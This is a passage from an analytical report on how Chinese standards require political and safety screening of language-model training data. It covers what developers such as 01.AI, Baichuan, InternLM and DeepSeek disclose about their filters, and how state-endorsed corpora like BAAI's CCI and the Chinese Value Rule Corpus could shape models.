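If a company checked its data with a separate tool, it could fail even when almost all the data is clean. Suppose the tool is as accurate as the original filter but makes its mistakes on different documents. It would catch 1,800 of the 2,000 remaining banned documents and wrongly flag about 28,500 harmless ones. The measured qualified rate would be 96.8 percent, below the required 98, although 99.8 percent of the documents are clean. Companies therefore have a good reason to reuse their own filter, even though a separate tool would be a more informative check.

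### How the rules changed from 2023 to 2025

TC260 published the earliest version of the procedure, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, in October 2023. The draft already contained the 5 percent limit, the 31 risks, the 10,000 keywords and both checks on filtered data. In February 2024 the committee issued the finished text as TC260-003, a "technical document", which ranks below a national standard.

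TC260-003 had no legal force, but Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* explained why companies would follow it anyway. The Interim Measures required a safety assessment without giving its criteria, and this was the only official document that did. Regulators could use it too. TC260 then developed it into the national standard, which officials issued in April 2025. The main changes that affect training data are these:

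| Subject | Draft, October 2023 | TC260-003, February 2024 | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source over 5 percent | Goes on a blacklist | Developer must not collect it, or must not train on it | Same as TC260-003 |
| Content that counts | 20 types in the CAC's 2019 rules | Mainly the 29 risks | Mainly the 29 risks |
| Legally blocked information | Banned | Banned, with a wider definition | No clause |
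| Foreign sources | Developer must mix them with domestic ones | Developer must mix them if it needs them | Same as TC260-003 |
| 10,000 keywords | Required | Recommended, with weekly updates | In an appendix for reference |
| Manual check | 4,000 items in total | 4,000 items in total | 4,000 items of each type |
| Another company's base model | Only if filed with the regulator | Only if filed with the regulator | No clause |

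The blacklist gave a source a lasting label. The later versions apply the test to a particular collection, so a developer can presumably return to a rejected site and test it again.

The change in what counts towards the 5 percent probably helped commercial news sites. The CAC's 2019 rules also cover celebrity gossip, which is not among the 29 risks, so a popular tabloid could have failed under the October draft without publishing anything about politics.

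The clause on foreign sources changed in the other direction. Georgetown's translators read the October draft as requiring Chinese companies to include more foreign-language content. Four months later the committee added the condition "if it is necessary", which allowed developers to do without foreign data.

The rule on blocked information had the clearest political purpose. In October 2023 it covered information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws, and a note cited Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law, which lets authorities block prohibited material from abroad. TC260-003 extended the rule to information blocked under regulations and policy documents. Geopolitechs considered "policies" a more ambiguous category than laws, which made it harder for developers to know what was off limits.

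The next version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), omits the clause altogether, as does the final 2025 standard. Under TC260-003, a developer had to exclude a blocked foreign newspaper's articles, however harmless they were, whereas under the 2025 standard it can test the newspaper like any other source. However, the Interim Measures still require lawful sources, and a regulator could argue that a blocked site is not one.

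In May 2024 the drafters also dropped the rule that a company building on another developer's model must choose one that the developer has filed with the regulator. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) described this as a response to objections from the Chinese AI industry and noted that companies could now fine-tune foreign open models such as Meta's Llama 3. The change leaves a large gap in the screening of training data, because Meta chose Llama's pre-training data without any Chinese source test, and a company in Beijing that downloads the model can screen only the data it adds.

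The final standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), also made the size of the keyword library and the pass marks of 96 and 98 percent formally guidance. In TC260-003, Appendix A was "normative", meaning that it formed part of the requirements. The Chinese text of the final standard labels both the risk list and the assessment methods 资料性, "for reference". The main text still requires developers to test sources and filter everything, and it uses the risk list to define what they must remove.

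### Tracing each record to its source

The companion standard on pre-training and fine-tuning data, GB/T 45652-2025, repeats the pass marks for filtered data in its main text. The State Administration for Market Regulation treats them there as conditions for compliance, although this is also a recommended standard. It calls for a sample of 4,000 items from the whole dataset, as TC260-003 did, rather than from each type of data.

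The companion standard's main addition is a system for tracing documents. The 2025 standard already requires developers to keep records of what they collect themselves. The companion standard also requires metadata, the information attached to each item, to include a web page's address or, for an item from somebody else's dataset, the names of the dataset and the organisation. If a company trains on what users type into its chatbot, the metadata must include the name of the service and an identifier for the user. Developers must also keep training batches separate and label them so that they can trace the content.

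With these labels, a developer who learns that a website has published banned content can find all the pages that came from it and leave them out of the next model's training data. The labels are much less useful for a model that has already been trained, because its weights do not record which page contributed what.

The companion standard recommends removing identifying details from personal information, yet it requires an identifier for each user whose conversations enter the training data. A person's political questions to a chatbot could therefore be stored in a dataset with an identifier that can be traced to that person.

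Georgetown has translated only a draft of the companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), and the final text is stricter in several ways. The draft had no 5 percent limit on sources. It required developers only to identify and record risky content during pre-processing, while the final text requires them to remove it. The draft had assessors check at least 100 items for correct metadata, and the final text raises this to 1,000 for each type of source. The final text is looser on one point, because the draft required metadata on every item, while the final text sets out what developers must include "when adding" it. This may make little difference in practice, since assessors still expect to find the metadata on the items they sample.

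The final text also adds a requirement that each source supply at least 1 percent of the data of its type, such as Chinese text or images. If every web domain counted as a source, a developer could use at most 100 domains for its Chinese text, which would rule out any normal web crawl. The assessment section instead refers to each *kind* of source, such as websites, other organisations and users. This is probably the intended meaning, because developers could comply with it.

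Developers must also build separate keyword libraries and classifiers for each language in their data. The 2025 standard sets a total of 10,000 keywords but doesn't mention languages, so a company could have met it with an almost entirely Chinese list that let through English accounts of the events its Chinese keywords covered. For text, the companion standard adds a library of ambiguous terms. "Six-four", for instance, is a common Chinese term for 4 June 1989, but the same digits appear in football scores and prices.

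One of the companion standard's checks is much stricter than the pass mark of 96 percent. Assessors search at least 1,000 items that the developer has already processed for illegal and unhealthy information. They expect to find none, except in items the developer has recorded and kept out of training. Such a sample from the filtered data in the earlier example, which was 99.8 percent clean, would have about an 88 percent chance of including at least one banned document. The data would therefore usually fail this check, at least until the developer removed what the assessors had found, even though it would easily pass the check that allows 4 percent.

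## What Chinese developers report removing and adding

Developers show their keyword lists and sampling records to assessors but not to the public, so outsiders learn about the filters mostly from the technical papers that companies publish with their models. Those papers are voluntary and written for other engineers, so they may mention a politically important step only briefly, though some of the early ones were surprisingly frank.

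### Blocked words and favoured websites in the early papers

*Yi* (2024) describes how the Beijing start-up 01.AI turned pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, into 3.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of English and Chinese training text. One of its classifiers, the "Safety Scorer", removed documents with "toxic content, such as violence, pornography, and political propaganda". 01.AI also blocked certain words, domains and web addresses, but said this was to remove low-quality text.

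This is the clearest admission of a political filter in any of these papers, though 01.AI did not explain whose propaganda it meant. An even-handed classifier would remove much of Chinese state media as well as the leaflets of banned movements. Because 01.AI answers to Chinese regulators, it seems unlikely to have built a classifier that labels a *People's Daily* editorial as toxic.

Baichuan, another Beijing company, both removed and added material. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company filtered out "violence, pornography, racial discrimination, hate speech, and more". The company then collected several million Chinese and English pages from "hundreds of reputable websites that represent various positive value domains", including policy, law, vulnerable groups and traditional virtues, and made these pages more likely to be sampled during training. Making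 a page five times as likely to be sampled has about the same effect as putting five copies of it in the dataset.

Chinese websites about policy and law mostly belong to the government or quote it, so this step probably gave official text more weight. These pages can't have been a large share of the total, though. If they averaged 1,000 tokens each, five million pages would make up 0.2 percent of the 2.6 trillion tokens Baichuan used, or about 1 percent at five times the normal weight. The page length and the weight are guesses, because the paper gives neither. The extra weight would matter most on subjects that few other pages cover.

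The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), about a model from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the most exact numbers. The developers blocked about 13 million "unsafe" domains and 36,289 "unsafe" words, over three times the 10,000 keywords in the national standards. They chose the words cautiously because a word filter can delete a lot of harmless text, and they added classifiers for toxicity and pornography to catch what the lists missed. They used Google's Perspective tool to label examples for the pornography classifier.

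*WanJuan-CC* (2024), which describes an English web dataset filtered with blocklists of exactly the same size, gives more detail on the toxicity classifier. The classifier was trained on comments from a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle, with labels for toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting and hateful text. None of these labels is political or specific to China. The blocklists are harder to judge because neither paper prints them. Most of the 13 million domains are presumably pornography, gambling and spam, but the list could also include overseas Chinese newspapers.

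*YAYI 2* (Luo, Kong and colleagues, 2023) describes a model from Beijing Wenge and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The developers started with 240 terabytes of text and kept 10.6, or 4.4 percent. Most of the loss probably came from removing duplicates and badly formatted pages, but they also searched the text for sensitive words and then ran a classifier on it. The classifier's training examples covered pornography, violence, discrimination, hate speech, threats to personal safety and illegal content. The examples also included medical text, so that the classifier would not mistake it for indecent content.

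Luo and colleagues also set out to remove "fake news, rumors, and other potentially misleading content", but did not explain how they decided what was a rumour. During fine-tuning, they taught the model to apologise and refuse when a question involved something illegal or violated "relevant policies and laws". Because this rule includes policies, it covers more than requests for help with crimes.

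In its 2024 paper on the V2 model, DeepSeek used the vaguest term, saying it filtered out "contentious" content tied to regional cultures. It also reported somewhat weaker results on culture-specific benchmark questions, a drawback of this kind of filter that developers seldom report.

Baichuan 2 and YAYI 2 both appeared in 2023, before TC260 finished its first technical document, so some Chinese developers were already screening their data with rules and classifiers.

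### Telling a political filter from a safety filter

Western developers also filter their training data, in some cases to exclude false information. The American developers of *Olmo 3* (2025) dropped pages with banned words in their web addresses, which removed about 1 percent of the pool. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model whose developers used a public blocklist that covers adult sites, malware, phishing and "fake news".

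*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) sorts developers by filtering strategy and groups Alibaba's Qwen and 01.AI's later Yi-Lightning with Google's Gemma and an earlier version of OLMo, because all four used toxicity classifiers. The grouping is fair as a description of the technique, but a classifier learns what "toxic" means from labelled examples, and two companies can train the same software on different ones. 01.AI counted political propaganda as toxic in its first paper, while none of the Kaggle labels refers to politics.

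To tell what a filter does, an outsider needs the examples, the word list or at least the names of the categories. Few developers publish enough:

| Reported step | Ordinary reading | Political reading | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing political propaganda (*Yi*) | Spam from influence campaigns | Criticism of the Party | Political, but the target is unclear |
| Removing toxic comments (*InternLM2 Technical Report*) | Insults, threats and obscenity | None in the labels | Ordinary safety filter |
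| Blocking unsafe domains and words (*InternLM2 Technical Report*) | Pornography, gambling and malware | Foreign news sites and dissidents' names | Impossible to tell |
| Removing fake news and rumours (Luo and colleagues) | Miracle cures and hoaxes | Reports that officials deny | Impossible to tell |
| Favouring positive-value sites (Yang and colleagues) | Legal advice and charities | Government policy pages | Probably some of each |
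| Removing contentious content (DeepSeek's V2 paper) | Inflammatory arguments about religion or race | Foreign views on democracy or Taiwan | Impossible to tell |

"Contentious" is ambiguous because people disagree about which questions are settled. Taiwan's status is contentious in most of the world, but the Chinese government treats it as settled. A reviewer who shares that view might remove an article that presents both sides and keep one that gives only Beijing's position. The same reviewer could also use the word without a political motive, to remove a heated argument about abortion.

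Even an ordinary safety filter can have unintended political effects. A violence filter might well flag a witness's account of soldiers shooting people in June 1989, but it would pass an official statement about the restoration of order that doesn't mention the deaths. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pre-training filters and chatbot guardrails, includes a milder case: an annotator objected that removing a sentence would mean "loss of some political points of view". The audit was not specifically about Chinese filters.

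The term "sensitive" covers even more. Yang and colleagues built a safety test for Baichuan's chatbots. Its "sensitive topics" category includes racial hatred, international politics, legal loopholes and relations between humans and AI. One sample question is "Do you support hegemonism?", and another is whether humans or AI are smarter. Chinese diplomats use the word "hegemonism" mainly about the United States.

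On these topics, Yang and colleagues gave Baichuan's larger chatbot a safety score of 87.1 percent and Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 a score of 53.4 percent. Both scored 99 percent on profanity. Meta had evidently trained its model for safety, but not for what Baichuan meant by sensitive topics. Baichuan wrote the questions and the principles for judging the answers, so the gap mostly reflects the two companies' different ideas of safety.

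The ambiguity is worst where the subject is already political. *From Curated Data to Scalable Models* (2025) describes a Tibetan-language model whose developers collected text from 45 Tibetan websites and removed "sensitive content" using a hand-compiled list of terms. The paper does not define the phrase, so the list could contain sexual slang, the Dalai Lama's name or both.

Companies that moderate online content do have a separate category for politics. In *Yuvion VL*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a moderation model on material from real moderation work. They list "politically sensitive content" as a category alongside pornography, violence, extremism and fraud. A developer with such examples could easily train a political filter for pre-training data and describe it in a paper as a safety classifier.

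### What the later papers leave out

DeepSeek's papers disclosed less about filtering as its models became better known. The data section of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes adding more mathematics, code and languages and reducing repetition, for a total of 14.8 trillion tokens, but mentions no filter for harmful or contentious content.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a dataset of more than 32 trillion tokens and names one filter for web pages. The filter removes "batched auto-generated and templated content" because training on too much machine-written text can make a model worse. This filter is unrelated to politics, but DeepSeek built the V4 data on the V3 data and largely kept the earlier processing, so it may still have used older filters that the paper does not mention.

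DeepSeek gave a fuller list in a document for users, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*. It said that automatic filters remove "hate speech, pornography, violence, spam, or potential infringement", and that algorithms and human reviewers also look for "statistical biases" in the data and reduce their effect on "the model's values". That could mean correcting a dataset in which every nurse is a woman, or one in which most articles about China come from American newspapers.

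The South China Morning Post noted that DeepSeek published the document while Beijing was tightening its oversight of the industry. The Chinese standards require political filtering, yet the list contains no political category. Either DeepSeek runs a political filter that it left off the list, or it does not fully comply with the standards. The first seems more likely, because DeepSeek helped to draft the 2025 standard.

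Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) grades developers on what they disclose. Its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company credit for naming its data-processing methods and their purposes, but none for explaining how it carries out those methods. DeepSeek also scores zero on disclosure of its largest public datasets, its web crawler and its licensed sources. The grading is fairly generous about purposes. One of the sample answers is "removes toxic data", so a developer can get that point without defining "toxic".

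Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes the company's Qwen3 paper, which lists 36 trillion tokens of training data, including code, science, books and synthetic text, in 119 languages and dialects. But the report gives Alibaba a zero for explaining how it acquired the data.

The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, but this doesn't prove that disclosure has shrunk. Part of the fall may come from changes to the test and the group of companies, because the 2025 edition introduced new questions and graded DeepSeek, Alibaba and the American company xAI for the first time. Neither Chinese company has an earlier score for comparison.

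DeepSeek's own papers are better evidence of reduced disclosure. The V2 paper described a content filter and its downside, but the data sections for V3 and V4 mention neither. Establishing a trend among Chinese developers would require the same comparison, model by model, for Moonshot's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and Baidu's Ernie. The omission also may not be politically motivated. The Stanford index found that training data is one of the areas where companies in general disclose least, and developers everywhere have reason to worry about copyright claims and about rivals copying their methods.

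### What filtering costs

*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could reuse AI safety tools, explains that a pre-training filter is hard to undo. Restoring the missing information requires fine-tuning the model, putting the information in the prompt, or retraining the model, which takes enormous computing power. Software that controls a finished model's answers is much easier to change.

This makes pre-training poorly suited to political censorship. Officials can ban a topic long after the developer filtered the data, or allow one again after the model has been trained without it. A sensible company would therefore remove the obvious material from the data and leave finer political judgements to fine-tuning and output filters, though no developer has described its reasoning in these terms.

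The amount of text lost depends heavily on how strictly a developer sets its filter. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), researchers scored a large collection of English web pages for toxicity with Google's Perspective and tried three cut-offs:

| Documents removed | Share of the collection left |
|---|---|
| Score above 0.2 | 85 percent |
| Score above 0.1 | 57 percent |
| Score above 0.05 | 22 percent |

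The classifier and its definition of toxicity were the same each time. A paper that names a classifier but not the cut-off therefore omits much of what determines which documents are removed. For example, the developers of InternLM2 reported removing documents that scored below a threshold but did not give the number.

Strict filtering may hurt large developers more than small ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on raw web text with models trained on filtered versions of it. Some of those versions kept half of the original text, and one kept only 2.1 percent. The raw text gave better results only when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. In 2024, 01.AI preferred three trillion carefully filtered tokens to ten trillion with little filtering. Two years later, DeepSeek used more than ten times as many tokens as 01.AI, and a company training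 at that scale has a stronger reason to keep as much text as it can.

However, those experiments concern filters that remove repetition and junk. A political filter that removes a few percent of the documents would probably have little effect on a model's average ability, because the loss is concentrated in certain subjects and nearly all the mathematics, code and ordinary prose remains.

How much other text a filter removes depends on how cleanly the developer can separate the banned subject from related material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an attempt to remove text about biological threats and keep the rest of biology. The developers had a language model check their list of blocked keywords and remove terms that belonged to general biology or were common in ordinary text. Chinese political history can't be separated as cleanly, because "students", "square" and "Beijing" are ordinary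 words, and a history of China's economic reforms in the 1980s leads directly to the protests of 1989.

This loss would hardly show up in the usual benchmarks. Yang and colleagues published Baichuan 2's scores on MMLU, an American collection of multiple-choice exams. The larger model got 84 percent on US foreign policy and 81 percent on world religions, so the filtering had clearly not removed foreign politics or religion as subjects. It got only 34 percent on moral scenarios, slightly less than the smaller model. Political filtering could explain that score, but so could the format of the questions or the model's limited reasoning. DeepSeek's explanation for V2's weaker results on cultural questions deserves the same caution, since a test score alone can't show which pages are missing from the training data.

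Chinese benchmarks can reward developers for training on official text. C-Eval, a widely used collection of Chinese exam questions, includes Marxism, Mao Zedong Thought, and ideological and moral cultivation. Baichuan's larger model scored about 80 percent on each subject. A developer could expect to raise these scores by adding Party textbooks to its training data, but not by keeping accounts of banned events.

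### Why foreign text remains

Chinese developers still train on a lot of foreign text, and the simplest reason is that there is more of it. In InternLM2's data, English web pages made up 67.5 percent of the text by size and Chinese web pages 19 percent. With books and technical literature included, English came to 73 percent. YAYI 2's data had an unusually high share of Chinese, at 41.5 percent, but most of it was in other languages.

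Chinese developers need foreign-language data for more than volume. Much of the world's scientific and technical writing is in English, as are many of the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Companies also want users abroad. For V4, DeepSeek assembled a larger multilingual dataset to improve the model's grasp of little-known facts "across different cultures". This was a marked change from two years earlier, when it removed contentious content tied to regional cultures.

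The results on MultiLoKo, a test of local knowledge in many languages, fit this aim. The smaller V4 model scored 42.2, against 38.7 for DeepSeek's previous model, which was more than twice as large. The larger V4 model scored 51.1. DeepSeek attributes the improvement to its architecture and training methods as well as better data, so the extra foreign text can't account for all of it.

Developers also use sources that the Chinese state blocks. China has blocked all language editions of Wikipedia since 2019, but Luo and colleagues list it among the texts they collected for YAYI 2, and 01.AI trained a classifier to favour web pages that resemble Wikipedia in quality. TC260's rule against using blocked information, which the drafters dropped in 2024, would have conflicted with using Wikipedia, an ordinary step in building a language model.

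Foreign text is also harder to filter. Luo and colleagues translated examples between Chinese and English so that their classifier would recognise banned content in both. That is manageable for two languages, but Qwen3's data covers 119 languages and dialects. The companion standard's language-by-language rule could require more than a hundred keyword libraries and as many classifiers for a dataset like Qwen3's. A filter is likely to be weakest in the languages its developers can't read.

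Some foreign material also arrives in Chinese or on harmless-looking websites. In a statement quoted by Stanford CRFM, DeepSeek said it had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A list of blocked foreign newspapers would not catch, for example, a ChatGPT summary of modern Chinese history that a student in Shanghai posted on a homework forum.

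## Datasets built or endorsed by the state

Chinese developers can also train on text that a state body has supplied or endorsed. Since late 2023, government-backed groups have released several large datasets for Chinese models, and Party newspapers now offer their archives as training data. Officials usually say this is needed because good Chinese text is scarce, but some advocates of the policy are at least as worried about politics.

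### The shortage of Chinese text

Chinese training text is in short supply, but the figures quoted for the shortage are poorly sourced. *CCI3.0-HQ* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), attributes the small size of open Chinese datasets to a lack of Chinese sources online. In *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, Cowhig (2026) puts Chinese at about 4 percent of the pages in a recent Common Crawl snapshot and English at about 42 percent, but he took those numbers from a ChatGPT answer. The linguist Qu Weiguang (2024), in *大规模精加工通用语料库建设的范例*, repeats a claim that Chinese makes up less than 1 percent of the high-quality text used to train models such as GPT-4. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's data mix.

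Lin responded to the shortage by proposing to relax controls on training data. *突破人工智能大模型的“数据瓶颈”* (Li Xingteng, Feng and Huang, 2025) proposes a national platform to run Chinese corpora (large collections of text) because existing ones fall short in quantity and quality.

In *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考*, Li Dong (2024), who works at the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that the political leaning of a chatbot's answers depends mainly on its training text. He wants the state to treat Chinese corpora as a national strategy, keep their content in the "correct political direction" and open them to the public, partly to gain influence over international opinion.

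These two aims call for different datasets. A developer short of text wants as much decent writing as possible, including writing that no official has read, whereas Li's plan requires somebody to judge the content. Some state projects serve the first aim. China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026) describes the Aocang corpus, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences' library and nearly 100 research institutions built to supply AI systems with reliable scientific data. They named it after a state granary of the Qin dynasty.

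### The cybersecurity association's corpus

The best-known politically endorsed dataset comes from the Cyber Security Association of China. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus* says the association's committee on AI security announced the first batch on 20 December 2023. The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* reported that the dataset had 100 million entries, but wrongly placed the committee inside the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The association produces the corpus under the CAC's guidance, which may explain the error.

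The association released the latest version, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, on 15 September 2026. IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026) relays the association's announcement. The association and the national computer emergency response centre worked with several companies to assemble the 120 gigabytes of text, including Baidu, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, the question-and-answer site Zhihu and Wenge, the developer of YAYI 2. Anyone who registers and passes an identity check can download or request the data.

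The announcement describes the data as "trusted" and the processing as strict, but it names no banned subjects, filtering method or error rate. Cowhig, who translated it, chose a title about ideological purity, though in his own text he suggests only that suspect material "may be filtered out". Political screening seems very likely, given the CAC's role. Outsiders cannot tell whether this corpus is any cleaner than one a developer could build by following the 2025 standard.

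The corpus has not obviously grown. A Chinese character normally takes up three bytes, so the 120 gigabytes in version 4.0 hold about 40 billion characters, or roughly 25 to 40 billion tokens depending on how a model splits the text. The first release had 50 billion tokens. The association built version 4.0 "on the basis of" the earlier three and added new data, which could mean that each version is a separate instalment. The total would then be larger, but the announcement does not give the sizes of the other versions.

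The association's partners also release data with little political content through this channel. *中文互联网基础语料4．0等三类高质量数据集正式发布* (2026), a People's Daily report reposted by 网易, lists two datasets released on the same day. One covers cyberattacks and software flaws, and the other contains 100,000 texts and 100,000 images for research on detecting AI-generated material.

### What BAAI's filters reward

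BAAI, a government-backed research institute, has released far more text in its Chinese Corpora Internet (CCI) series. It published the first dataset on 29 November 2023, three weeks before the association's, to address a scarcity of "high-quality safety datasets" in Chinese. The second contains about 179 million documents and 531 gigabytes. BAAI's *CCI3 Data* describes stricter cleaning and "trusted sources" for the third. Wang and colleagues list news, social media and blogs among the raw material, so the trusted sources can't be official media alone.

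Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of filtering. Their safety filter works on whole websites, excluding adult sites and domains "identified as harmful by safety standards", but they don't name the standards or publish the list of excluded sites. Any deliberate political exclusion probably happens in this filter.

The remaining steps concern quality. BAAI removes near-duplicates and badly formed pages, then uses a classifier to estimate whether reliable sources such as Wikipedia, e-books and news articles would refer to a text. To produce a smaller, better dataset, CCI3.0-HQ, it adds a second classifier that looks for educational value:

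1. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B model scored 145,000 random web pages from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational).
2. People and GPT-4 checked some of the scores and agreed with more than 80 percent of them.
3. BAAI trained a much smaller model to imitate the scores, because running the large one on everything would have cost too much.
4. The small model rated about 1.5 billion pages, and BAAI kept those that scored at least 3.

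BAAI borrowed this method from FineWeb-edu, an English dataset whose scoring favours material at the level of primary and middle school. A clear explanation of photosynthesis gets a high score and an advertisement a low one, for reasons unrelated to socialism.

The recipe can still tilt the political content of what remains, because an official lesson on Party history reads more like a textbook than a witness's angry blog post does. But the classifier scores writing style rather than political position, so a calm scholarly essay criticising the Party would also score well if its website had survived the safety filter. The small model also makes many mistakes. The paper's accuracy figures imply that it found only about 38 percent of the pages that Qwen had rated educational.

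BAAI tested the refined dataset by training small models, with half a billion parameters each, on 100 billion tokens. With Chinese text only, the average benchmark score rose from 0.326 on the unrefined dataset to 0.350 on the refined one. The score on C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions, rose from 0.294 to 0.331. Random guessing would score about 0.25 on C-Eval, so these are weak models, and the test shows only that training on educational pages helps models answer exam questions.

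Zheng and Yang (2026), in *人工智能就绪的公共语料库*, make a similar distinction for public corpora in general. They judge technical readiness, such as whether a model can train on the text, separately from public qualities such as openness and legitimacy, so a dataset could do well on one and badly on the other.

The fourth CCI release looks more like a general web corpus than a list of approved readings. BAAI's *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation* lists 5.2 terabytes of Chinese web pages and 22 terabytes of English ones. The English pages come mostly from Nemotron-CC, the American chipmaker Nvidia's filtered version of Common Crawl. BAAI thanks 14 institutions for Chinese data, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, MiniMax and Moonshot. A company that downloads CCI 4.0 therefore gets some text that its competitors selected by their own criteria.

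### A quarter of a million rules of conduct

The Chinese Value Rule Corpus is much more openly about values. It contains 257,609 short rules that join a judgement to an action, such as "you should give up your seat to an elderly passenger" (an invented example). Wu, Shen and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several Beijing institutes built the corpus, which they describe in *C-VARC* (2025). They started by dividing the twelve core socialist values into 50 narrower ones.

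The rules come from more varied sources than the values framework suggests. Wu and colleagues took 71,411 candidate rules, about 27 percent of the initial collection, from two English-language datasets of everyday morality, after using Qwen2.5-72B to remove those that didn't fit. They used the same model to extract the rest from Chinese material that included Zhihu posts and the People's Daily. Forty annotators then reviewed 36,000 rules and found only 204 that conflicted with the framework. Most of the corpus concerns ordinary personal behaviour, on which Chinese and American rules largely agree.

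To test models, Wu and colleagues looked for subjects on which their rules and the English ones gave contrasting guidance. They wrote 170 scenarios on six themes. Each offered a choice between the Chinese rule, the English one and a distractor. On drugs, seven Chinese and American models picked the Chinese option almost every time. On politics they split by country:

| Who answered | Chose the Chinese option on politics |
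|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 86 percent |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80 percent |
| GPT-4o | 47 percent |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47 percent |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 percent |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25 percent |
| Five Chinese annotators | 86 percent on average |

Claude and Gemini chose the Chinese option less often than the 33 percent expected by chance. Qwen's score deserves less weight because Qwen also extracted the rules and wrote the scenarios. The corpus came out after these models were finished, so it cannot explain the gap, and the Chinese companies had reached similar positions by other means.

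In the first version of *CVC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) reported that the models preferred the corpus's options in over 70.5 percent of cases and took this as confirming its "universality". In the revised version they treat politics separately, where the average was 57.1 percent, and claim only cultural relevance within the chosen framework. The narrower claim is right, because a high average on drugs and suicide doesn't show agreement about politics.

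### Party newspapers and the Xi Jinping model

The People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, has what it calls a corpus of mainstream values (主流价值语料库). "Mainstream" here means the values the Party promotes, whether or not most people hold them. The copyright page on the newspaper's website offers corpora for large models alongside its usual licences for articles and photographs.

People's Daily Online also leads a "mainstream values" corpus alliance. The website's *主流价值语料生态联盟召开工作会* (2026) calls such text the "fuel" of large models and says it should be high-quality, lawful and diverse. The People's Daily's *媒体融合发展论坛发言摘编* (2026) lists iFlytek, the academic database CNKI and Peking University among the partners in a platform that helps news organisations clean and label their archives for training.

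The same report describes an AI machine that a People's Daily company and the software firm Kingsoft have built for government offices and state-owned companies. It draws on the mainstream values corpus to draft, check and format official documents. This is a sensible use of a narrow archive, because official notices are supposed to follow the style of the People's Daily. Xinhua has built a current-affairs assistant on its own reporting, and the agency's secretary-general, Xu Yuchang, spoke of using mainstream values to steer algorithms.

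The CAC's research institute built a model around Xi Jinping Thought, the official name for the president's political philosophy. The Decoder's *China tests "Xi Jinping LLM" as a politically aligned language model*, which relies on a South China Morning Post story, reported that the model also covers selected cyberspace topics. It also reported that the model can answer questions, write reports and translate between Chinese and English. The institute credited the "professionalism and authority of the corpus" for the quality of the model's output. At the time, the institute was testing the model internally and had not released it to the public.

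The institute described a curated "knowledge base" but not how it made the model. It may have trained a model from scratch, fine-tuned an existing one, or connected an existing one to a library of approved documents. Training from scratch seems the least likely, because Xi's speeches and some material on internet policy contain far too little text to teach a model to translate.

### What a small approved corpus can change

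Even BAAI's collections are small compared with the more than 32 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's V4. All the token counts below except the first are rough conversions from file sizes.

| Chinese text | Approximate tokens | Size relative to V4's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Association's first release | 50 billion | 0.2 percent |
| Association's corpus 4.0 | 25 to 40 billion | 0.1 percent |
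| CCI 2 | 110 to 180 billion | 0.3 to 0.6 percent |
| CCI 4.0, Chinese web pages | 1.1 to 1.7 trillion | 3 to 5 percent |

A developer could increase the influence of corpus 4.0 by repeating it, as Baichuan did with its favoured websites. But to make it 5 percent of a training run of that size, the developer would have to include it at least 40 times. A model learns little from the fortieth copy of the same article and may start to reproduce it word for word.

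Repeating approved text has much more effect on a narrow subject. Suppose the ordinary web data contains 10,000 pages about a minor Party congress and the approved corpus adds 2,000. If the developer repeats the approved pages five times, half of the training text about that congress is approved text. On a widely discussed subject, the same 2,000 pages would hardly matter, and ordinary web data already contains plenty of state-coordinated media.

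Fine-tuning needs far less text than pretraining. A few thousand examples can shift a model's moral judgements, though not always in the intended direction. Wu and colleagues used their rules to generate 5,000 questions, had DeepSeek-V4-Pro answer them, and fine-tuned two small models on the results. On a test of Chinese moral judgement, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 81.5 to 86.1 percent and Llama 3.1 8B's from 62.9 to 66.0 percent. Fine-tuning on 5,000 questions generated from only the names of values, without the rules, improved Qwen's score less and lowered Llama's to 53.1 percent.

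The two small models were never given the rules themselves, and neither was DeepSeek's model when it wrote the answers. The corpus determined the topics of the questions, but DeepSeek's model determined what counted as a good answer, so a state body that wanted to control the result would also have to approve the answers. The test measured everyday morality, and political opinions might be easier or harder to shift.

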